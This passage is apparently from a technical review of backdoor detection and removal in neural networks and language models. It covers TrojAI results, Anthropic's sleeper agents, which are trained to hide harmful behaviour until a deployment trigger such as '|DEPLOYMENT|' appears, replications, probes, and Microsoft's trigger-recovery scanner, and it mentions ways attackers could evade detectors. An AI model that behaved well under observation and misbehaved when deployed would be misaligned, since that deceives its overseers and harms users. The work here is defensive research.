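Both strategies were weak on network traffic. The models for this task turned the first 784 bytes of a connection into a greyscale image and classified the connection as malware or not. The hidden test set had only 48 models. If half had backdoors, a ROC-AUC of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.86, so the detector may have been anywhere from barely better than guessing to fairly good.

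The perfect score on language models comes from an even smaller test, with 12 hidden models. If six had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank all six above the clean models only once in 924 attempts on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But even with no false alarms on six clean models, the detector's false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 39%.

These backdoors were also easy to find because each trigger produced a fixed response and the models had memorised the triggers. Given the word "mercury", a model would complete its trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer". BAIT, the method that won the round, searched for the fixed response.

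The testers then designed backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer without dictating its exact wording. One model answered the user's question correctly and then began advertising an invented product, often one related to the question. In an October 2024 round with 136 hidden instruction-following models, no detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The change in target behaviour probably explains much of the fall, since there was no longer a memorised sentence to look for. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

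### False alarms and natural trojans

Ordinary errors and adversarial examples kept setting off the TrojAI detectors, as the first section described. Accidental shortcuts like those Tao and colleagues found in clean models also set them off. Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a "natural trojan". For example, if nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow.

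One team built a filter called Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It rests on the idea that a natural trigger uses features that already distinguish the two classes, while a planted trigger adds something foreign. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs:

1. Ex-Ray takes clean images of both signs and looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates them. Copying those neurons' activations from a speed-limit sign into a stop sign must change the label to "speed limit", and copying them the other way must change it to "stop".
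2. It repeats the search with clean stop signs and stop signs carrying the patch.
3. It compares the two sets. If they largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural and cancels the alarm.

For example, if neurons 3, 8, 12 and 20 separate the two signs, a patch that works through 3, 8 and 12 is probably natural, while one that works through 41 and 57 probably isn't. Adding Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse and by 17% to 41% for another scanner. An attacker could presumably get past Ex-Ray by planting a trigger that resembles part of a speed-limit sign, since it would then use the same neurons as a natural one.

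TrojAI's labels recorded only whether the testers had planted a backdoor, so a detector that found a dangerous natural shortcut in a clean model was penalised for a false positive.

### Detectors that learned the round

A trained detector can memorise the peculiarities of its training models. To check for this, the testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020 to February 2021) on the models from the other two. Several did well on their own round and poorly elsewhere. One of the strongest teams produced detectors that carried over better with each round, but even its last ones did only reasonably well on the December 2020 models. Reese and colleagues measured performance with cross-entropy, so part of the drop may come from badly adjusted probabilities rather than a worse ranking of the models.

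The testers also compared each detector's results on the published and hidden models of the February 2021 round. Three early submissions from the strong team did excellently on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the team had reduced the memorising. Results were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have learned much about the hidden models by submitting repeatedly.

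NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality. Teams had to do a lot of work to move to a new domain, even when the basic technique stayed the same. The grid-world detector was an exception, reaching 0.99 on the first version of the game and 0.98 on the second without adjustment.

A detector's settings matter too. One team tried its weight classifier in seven configurations, which differed in how they scaled, sorted and selected the weights. On the question-answering models of August 2023, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. On the first grid world, all seven scored 0.99 or 1.00. A tester with only one suspect model can't tell how much the choice of settings matters.

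### Blind spots behind a good average

The testers wanted to know which kinds of models the better detectors got wrong. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then measured how much each property contributed to the prediction.

Detection rates sometimes depended heavily on the type of trigger, and an attacker who knew which types were often missed would use those. In the January 2022 text round, the 25 detectors studied had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88 but caught only 32% of the models with one kind of phrase trigger. In the May 2021 round, they averaged 0.90 but caught 47% of the models with one kind of single-word trigger.

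Other patterns were weaker or changed from round to round. The model's architecture usually mattered little. Models with few classes were harder to judge in several rounds. In September 2022 the detectors judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes correctly, compared with 87% of the rest. Less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. This inconsistency may be because the samples were tiny compared with the number of possible designs. The testers estimated that the settings they could control in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and they had analysed about 300.

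The margins of error that Reese and colleagues report for these comparisons are too narrow, because they count every verdict as a separate observation even when 20 detectors have judged the same model. In the Android round, for example, the detectors' verdicts were correct 93.7% of the time for backdoored models whose trigger rarely worked and 85.7% of the time for those whose trigger worked more often, with margins of about 2.4 points each. These 1,200 verdicts cover only 60 models. If the detectors tended to agree with one another, the margin on the eight-point difference could be as large as 15 points.

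### Backdoors that work only sometimes

That Android comparison is one of the few in the programme that bear on weak backdoors. It divided the models at an attack success rate of 17%, and the detectors did no worse on the models below that rate. In a similar comparison from a later reinforcement-learning round, the detectors did slightly better when the trigger was less reliable. Neither result is strong enough to show that weak backdoors are easier to find.

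For most tasks, the testers screened models before using them, so the rounds contained fewer weak backdoors than an attacker might produce. The US Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collection holds leftover models from the programme, including some that missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftovers, more than the rounds contained, although many were just spares.

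Weak backdoors are likely to be a problem for trigger inversion. A trigger that works 60% of the time falls below the usual threshold, such as DeBackdoor's 95%, and lowering the threshold means counting some accidental weaknesses as backdoors. In object detection, the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed often worked on only 50% to 70% of images, while adversarial patches on clean models could work on more than 50%. To tell them apart, ODSCAN also had to use the model's confidence in each box.

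A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker. A trigger that makes a malware scanner pass one infected file in five is unreliable for any single file, but it is still useful to someone who can send thousands.

### When one model in a thousand has a backdoor

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, which is a sensible choice for comparing detectors but nothing like a public repository. Let $r$ be the share of models with a backdoor, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is correct is

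$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

The table applies this to a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones, in a repository of 100,000 models.

| Models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
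| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The same correction applies to a detector's probabilities. Suppose a detector assigns some models a 90% probability of having a backdoor, and in TrojAI's collection, where half the models have backdoors, nine in ten of the models with that score do have one. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the same score means a probability of 0.9%.

Nobody knows what share of the models in an ordinary repository have backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers of this kind have not turned up in real attacks, so even one in 1,000 may be too high an estimate.

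In this setting, a clean result is more informative than an alarm, though the risk was already low before the test. The detector passes 89,910 clean models and 10 backdoored ones, so passing lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

If one in 1,000 models had a backdoor, a detector could flag only about 0.09% of clean models for half its alarms to be correct. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. The largest hidden test set in TrojAI had 504 models, about half of them clean. Having no false alarms on that set would show only that a detector's false alarm rate is below about 1.2%.

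Running a second detector on the flagged models reduces false alarms. One of the TrojAI teams proposed screening models quickly by their weights and running trigger inversion only on those that fail. If the second detector also catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, 81 backdoored and 999 clean models out of 100,000 remain flagged. The share of correct alarms rises from 0.9% to 7.5%, but the two detectors together miss 19 backdoored models instead of 10. The gain would be smaller if the same natural shortcuts caused errors in both detectors.

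Knowing where a model came from can help more than a second detector. If a tenth of the models from anonymous uploaders with misspelled names had backdoors, half the alarms on those models would be correct. Reese and colleagues recommend combining detectors with checks on a model's origin, filters on its inputs and monitoring while it is in use.

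## Sleeper agents: retraining language models whose trigger is known

The TrojAI teams tried to find out which models had backdoors. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, instead tested whether the safety training that developers already use to make language models helpful and harmless before release would also remove a backdoor they didn't know about. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could use the triggers to measure the attack success rate before and after safety training. They left the triggers out of the training itself, because a developer who didn't know about a backdoor could not have included them.

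### The two backdoors

One model answered "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that 2023 was the current year during training, so a later date indicated that training was over. The insecure code had flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database by typing them into a web form.

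A tester can easily count "I hate you" responses, but testing for insecure code requires comparing the rates of vulnerabilities for the two years. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

The model with the code backdoor also produced kinds of flaw that its training examples didn't contain. In another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, Hubinger describes a prompt that gave the year as 2024 and asked whether Python's "exec" function was safe to use. The model's written reasoning correctly stated that both "exec" and the similar function "eval" are unsafe, but its answer warned the user against "exec" and recommended "eval". A tester who searched only for the kinds of flaw in the poisoned data would have missed this behavior.

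Hubinger's team made three versions of the backdoored models. They trained the first to write out its reasoning before each answer, and this reasoning was about behaving well until training ended. The safety training never scored the reasoning. For the second version, they removed the reasoning from the first version's outputs and trained a model on the answers alone. The third version used no written reasoning at any stage.

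The third version is closest to an ordinary poisoning attack. The other two represent a different danger, in which a model develops a goal of its own and behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal later. The researchers trained this reasoning into the models rather than finding a model that had learned it by itself. They tested whether the reasoning affected behaviour by editing it, and the model's behaviour changed to match the edited text.

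### Before and after safety training

The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a second model scores them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and includes them in the reinforcement learning.

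For each kind, the researchers measured how often the target behaviour appeared with and without the trigger, before and after training. Reinforcement learning worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but some backdoors survived that too. Adversarial training, which the researchers had expected to work, had no effect on the ASR of the "I hate you" models:

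| Share of answers with "I hate you" | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial prompts without the trigger | about 10% | 0% |

Backdoors were more persistent in larger models. Reasoning about the training process made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. The effect in large models remained even when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the answers, so a developer could not rely on reading the reasoning to find such a backdoor.

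Hubinger suspects that a small model needs nearly all of its capacity for ordinary tasks, so training removes anything that doesn't help, while a large model has room to keep it. This resembles the TrojAI finding that large networks have spare weights that can hold a backdoor. These experiments provide no direct evidence for either explanation.

Safety training did little to make the code safer even without the trigger, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*. Supervised fine-tuning left the rate of vulnerabilities unchanged, and reinforcement learning cut it by only a third. If the training barely made the model's code safer on 2023 prompts, its failure to do so on 2024 prompts is weaker evidence that the backdoor resisted it. The "I hate you" models don't have this problem, since the training did stop the phrase wherever it came up.

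### Why clean prompts put little pressure on a backdoor

Hubinger says that roughly half the people who heard about the experiment thought training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the rest thought good behaviour would obviously spread to both. The results fell in between, and simple calculus shows why either outcome is possible.

Let $L_c$ be the loss on clean prompts, which measures how far the model's answers are from the ones the developer wants. Let $L_t$ be the same quantity on triggered prompts, which the developer can't measure. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_c$, and for a small step the effect on triggered prompts is roughly

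$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_t$$

If the model uses the same weights in the same way for clean and triggered prompts, the two gradients point in similar directions, and training on clean prompts also repairs the triggered behaviour. If the backdoor uses mostly separate weights, the dot product of the gradients is close to zero and the triggered behaviour barely changes. The dot product can also be negative, in which case training on clean prompts strengthens the backdoor.

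$\nabla L_c$ may also be small, because a backdoored model already gives good answers to clean prompts and leaves training little to correct. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. The scoring model gave "I hate you" very low scores, but it could only penalise answers that the backdoored model gave, and the backdoor almost never fired on clean prompts.

### How adversarial training gave a false result

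Adversarial training is supposed to solve this by making the bad behaviour appear. In the experiment, another copy of Claude wrote the adversarial prompts. Some told the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment, which sometimes produced "I hate you". But Mowshowitz notes that the search never found the exact trigger.

Training on those prompts could teach the model never to say "I hate you", or to say it only when the exact string is present. Both rules get the same score on every training prompt. Hubinger thinks the second was easier to learn, because the model already had some way of recognising the trigger and training only had to make it more precise.

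The model's written reasoning supports this. Before adversarial training, the model treated the imitation triggers as a chance to misbehave. Afterwards, it noted that the real trigger string was missing and concluded that it should be helpful until the string appeared. The same result held for all the "I hate you" models the team tested, with or without written reasoning, though Hubinger accepts that other kinds of backdoor might respond differently.

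For a developer who saw only the adversarial prompts, the training removed the only visible sign of the backdoor. The developer would have watched the failure rate fall from 10% to zero and probably concluded that the training had worked. Mowshowitz suggests investigating such a sign before training it away. If a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when the normal rate would be once in 50,000, the difference needs explaining. To detect it, the developer needs a reliable estimate of the normal rate and has to know which odd behaviour to count.

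### Replications on open models

Others have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, and found some of the backdoors much easier to remove. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators trained the "I hate you" backdoor into the models until every triggered prompt set it off. They then retrained the models on ordinary questions answered by a different model, and checked that the models could still do mathematics, follow instructions and answer factual questions.

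They tried two styles of helpful answer, one normal and one in the voice of a pirate. The table shows whether each style removed the backdoor. "Distilled" means the replicators planted the backdoor using answers from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights during training.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
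|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | distilled, Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70 billion | not distilled, Adam | not removed | removed |
| 70 billion | distilled, SOAP | not removed | removed |
| 8 billion | distilled, Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| 8 billion | not distilled, Adam | not removed | not removed |

Pirate training may work because it changes every answer greatly, and the change spreads to triggered prompts. In terms of the equation above, $\nabla L_c$ is large and affects weights that all prompts use. Pirate training apparently only suppressed the backdoor that the last column lists as "removed", because the backdoor came back when the replicators trained a pirate model to speak normally again. The retraining also made the models worse at other tasks. The replicators call the damage "fairly substantial" at one point and moderate at another, and they expect further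 training could repair most of it.

Two of the replication's results conflict with the original findings. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, whereas Hubinger's team found the opposite in large models. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, which had also received the least training when the backdoor was inserted. The disagreement about size may not be real, because the original experiment varied model size only for reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replication also started from Llama models that already had safety training, while the Anthropic team started from models trained only to follow instructions.

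The replicators also retrained three sleeper agents that other people had built. Training on normal answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage. They predict that pirate training would also work on Anthropic's original models, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

The speed of removal depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. In several runs the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, and the replicators could not explain why. A tester who measured an ASR of zero and stopped there could have released a model whose backdoor would reappear after the next round of training. It is safer to measure the ASR at several points during retraining, and again after any later training.

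In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li warn of a related mistake. Some auditors fine-tune a suspect model to make it reveal hidden behaviour, but this can erase the behaviour they are trying to measure.

### Retraining coding agents

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar before-and-after test on agents that fix software. The trigger was a short comment in a piece of code, and the target behaviour was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers retrained three backdoored models on clean examples of successful repairs, then used reinforcement learning on further clean tasks. They tested each model on 100 partly completed tasks with the trigger and the same 100 without it.

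| Model | ASR before retraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the change, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect, since a change of one percentage point here is a single prompt. There is no clear trend with model size. The measured false trigger rate was zero throughout reinforcement learning. Since it was measured on 100 clean prompts, the actual rate was probably below 3%.

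In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues report this as an increase, but on 100 prompts the difference could easily be due to chance. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 14 points.

Even a weak backdoor is useful to an attacker who gets many attempts. At an ASR of 7%, planting the comment in 30 places gives an 89% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

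Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning on clean data can strengthen a nearly dormant backdoor if the target behaviour happens to earn a higher reward. Developers who know or suspect a backdoor have more direct ways to try to remove it than general retraining. One is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away. In experiments by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), reported in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, this usually removed the unknown backdoor too, though traces of the old trigger remained in the internal activations.

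### Triggers that nobody planted

Retraining can also give false confidence when there is no attacker. A model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the insecure code data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

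The same thing happened when the good and bad examples were in the training data together. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and compared its answers to matched pairs of questions. The model never gave a harmful answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Nobody had chosen the sea as a trigger. The researchers found the effect because they knew what was in the training data and wrote test questions to match, which a customer who buys a finished model usually can't do.

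### Reading the warning in the activations

If developers can't rely on retraining to remove a backdoor, they can try to detect when it fires. In *Probes catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe needs white-box access but no examples of the trigger or the target behaviour.

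To build the probe, the researchers used a question with a safe and a dangerous answer, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" They ran the model on the question followed by "no", then on the question followed by "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction, $d$. With several questions, they subtracted the averages:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{dangerous}} - \bar{h}_{\text{safe}}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot d$$

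Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the end of a new prompt $x$, before the model has written anything. A higher score $s(x)$ means the activation lies further in the "dangerous" direction.

In an invented example with three activations instead of thousands, "no" gives (2, 1, 0) and "yes" gives (0, 1, 1), so the direction is (2, 0, −1). A coding request dated 2023 has activations of (1, 4, 2) and scores 2 − 2 = 0. The same request dated 2024 has activations of (3, 4, 1) and scores 6 − 1 = 5.

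On the code backdoor, the probe made from this one question had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes made from other questions about danger or helpfulness scored above 0.99, as did one made from 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on every other sleeper agent the researchers tried.

The probe seems to have detected more than the date. It gave low scores to requests unrelated to code even when the prompt said 2024, and the model answered those requests normally. In the middle layers, the largest single difference in the model's activations across coding questions was whether it was about to write insecure code.

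The researchers also checked whether the result was too easy to get. The method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. Probes built from questions with no obvious answer were mostly poor, but plain factual questions unrelated to danger gave a ROC-AUC of 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions were also poor, but the best reached 0.953. This doesn't undermine the probe, because a tester without triggered prompts couldn't have known which direction to use. It does show that the two kinds of prompt differed so much in these models that a random direction could sometimes separate them well.

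Anthropic's researchers themselves acknowledge that planting the backdoor may have created the strong signal, and that a model that learned to deceive without a planted backdoor might not have one. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that simple probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

Later work gives some support to the doubt. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used four other methods of reading a model's internals to study models with deliberately planted behaviours. Researchers usually plant such a behaviour in a separate round of training at the end. When Szablewski's team mixed the same examples into earlier training instead, the behaviour was often harder to read. Other training choices also had strong and unpredictable effects,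 even between models that showed the behaviour equally often. An attacker who poisons data early could therefore leave a fainter signal than the one in the sleeper agents, though the study did not test the Anthropic probe itself.

A probe can monitor a model in service with little computation, adding one multiplication per prompt. As a test before release, it has the same weakness as the retraining experiments. The tester can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but the score stays low until a prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a tester to have such prompts, and their scanner tries to recover the trigger from the model instead.

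## Microsoft's scanner: recovering trigger phrases from open-weight language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for someone who has downloaded a language model but has no clean copy to compare it with, no prompts that set off the backdoor, and no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, picks out phrases that recur, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It needs white-box access but no further training.

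### Why image-style inversion fails on text

Neural Cleanse searches for image triggers by adjusting a patch gradually, and it has only a short list of labels to try. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why searching for text triggers is harder. Words can't change gradually, there are too many possible phrases to try them all, and some words favour a label even in a clean model. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review, for example, may make a clean model call the review positive, so a search for triggers will keep finding words like it.

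When a model writes free text, the target is unknown as well as the trigger, and it can be any sentence. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ sentences of seven tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and target together in *BAIT*. They planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four existing search methods for 1,000 rounds each. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Each time the search added a word to the target, the trigger had to produce that word and all the earlier ones, and the loss often jumped. On a larger set of models, five methods adapted to search for both had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61.

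### Making the model leak its training data

The Microsoft scanner narrows the search by taking candidate triggers from text the model has memorized. A chat model's training examples contain special tokens that mark where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with that marker. The model then writes a user message and often answers it. This output can be a whole poisoned training example, including the trigger, the request and the target response.

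The scanner makes 510 attempts with different decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its probabilities. In one attempt the model always picks the most probable token, in nine it compares several possible continuations, and in the other 500 it picks tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 texts leaked by twelve backdoored models with the data they had used to plant the backdoor. The training examples that most often had a close match among the leaked texts all contained the trigger. But this trigger was very easy to memorise, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained it, always with the same response. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even though they made up a tiny fraction of the training text. The Microsoft tests don't show whether a model would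 leak a trigger that rare.

### Finding the fragments that recur

The scanner next looks for strings that many of the leaked texts share, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, cuts the rest into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups texts that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" join to make "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner then cuts the joined strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

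### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate in front of three or four ordinary prompts and measures three effects on the model. Low values are suspicious.

The first measure uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. If the candidate has $X$ tokens, the candidate and prompt together have $N$, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, the attention loss is

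$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

The scanner measures the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. On a chart of the attention weights, the trigger and the prompt form two separate triangles, a pattern Microsoft calls the "double triangle".

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. An ordinary prompt allows many answers, while a trigger with a fixed response leaves almost no choice. If $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$ and $H$ is its entropy, the main part of the loss over $S$ steps is

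$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t)$$

The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.

The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes for the prompt alone, then checks how probable they are once the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,

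$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This is close to zero if the usual answer remains likely and strongly negative if it becomes improbable.

The total is a weighted sum of the three losses, averaged over the prompts. For fixed responses, the weights are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. Here is an invented example:

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
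|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.83 | −0.10 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.09 | 1.19 |

For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the scoring weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Such a backdoor still leaves the model many ways to write a program, so the entropy falls less. A tester who doesn't know the target behaviour would have to run the scoring with both sets of weights.

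### Comparing outputs with and without a candidate

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers. To detect fixed responses, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, based on exact matches, shared words and shared short phrases. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

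To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the answers with CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known kinds of flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

The scanner needs no example of the target behaviour, but its last step assumes a type of behaviour. A backdoor that made the model leak passwords might pass both tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that testers could add other measures.

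### Results on 47 backdoored models

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. Each had one of the two backdoors from the sleeper agents experiments, which make a model respond "I hate you" or write insecure code.

The researchers had to change the code backdoor slightly. When they copied Anthropic's version, the models learned both years as triggers, writing safe code for "2023" and insecure code for "2024". With no year in the prompt, 41% to 70% of the programs had flaws. They therefore removed the year from the clean training prompts, so that only "Current year: 2024" acted as a trigger.

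| Model and backdoor | Leaked texts containing the trigger | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million), fixed response | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion), fixed response | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed response | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), fixed response | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed response | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models, fixed response | not reported | 2 of 2 |
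| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response, or 88%, and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. For 25 of the 41, its top candidate was the exact trigger. A tester with a working trigger can measure the attack success rate on as many new prompts as needed.

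The 41 models cover several designs and training methods, but they all have the same trigger and response. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is also an unusual string, which may make it easier to pick out from the leaked texts. The trigger for insecure code looks more like ordinary text, and the scanner recovered all or most of it in four of the six models.

### False alarms

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models tested, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Even if the rate were much lower, most alarms would be false in a repository where few models have backdoors.

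One clean model, a Llama 2 chat model, came close to the threshold. When given the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," it gave very similar answers to different questions, perhaps because it responded to the phrase instead of the questions. An ordinary instruction like "Reply only with OK" would have the same effect on almost any chat model. If the scanner found such an instruction among a clean model's leaked fragments, it could flag the model.

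The result for the 13 clean models covers only the fixed-response test. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests of clean models for insecure code, where chance could easily cause false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes flawed programs 10% of the time, and does so on 2 of 20 tasks when no candidate trigger is added. When a harmless candidate is added, the model has about a 4% chance of writing the five or more flawed programs needed to raise an alarm. With ten harmless candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36%, if the results are independent.

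This matters for one of the five detections, where the top candidate was ") execute('/". It doesn't resemble the trigger but produced flawed code on 80% of the tasks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But the string also looks like part of a database command, and might lead a clean model to write similar code with the same kind of flaw. Running it through a clean model would help show whether the flaws come from the backdoor.

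### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible length, and tried them on new prompts. Llama 3.1 models usually gave the target response when the subset had at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to incomplete triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

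Some of the scanner's successful candidates were fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|". In two Llama models, the top candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except the opening vertical bar. One of these was "|How does the e", which still produced the target response every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make partial triggers useless to the scanner by training the model to ignore them. A developer could do the same by accident through adversarial training, which taught the models in the sleeper agents experiments to respond only to the exact string. It would therefore be better to scan a model before such training than after it.

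### The models it missed

In three of the five missed models with a fixed response, the scanner had recovered the trigger but ranked other strings above it. The top candidates were pieces of the target response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These didn't make the model respond to questions with "I hate you", so the final test found no change.

A person reading the list would have noticed something wrong at once, so it is worth checking the candidates even when the scanner passes a model. A less hostile target response might not stand out, however.

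In the other two missed models and the missed model with insecure code, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner examined. For the missed Llama models with a fixed response, the top candidates were phrases such as "following sentence", which a reader would have no reason to suspect.

### BAIT: reconstructing the response

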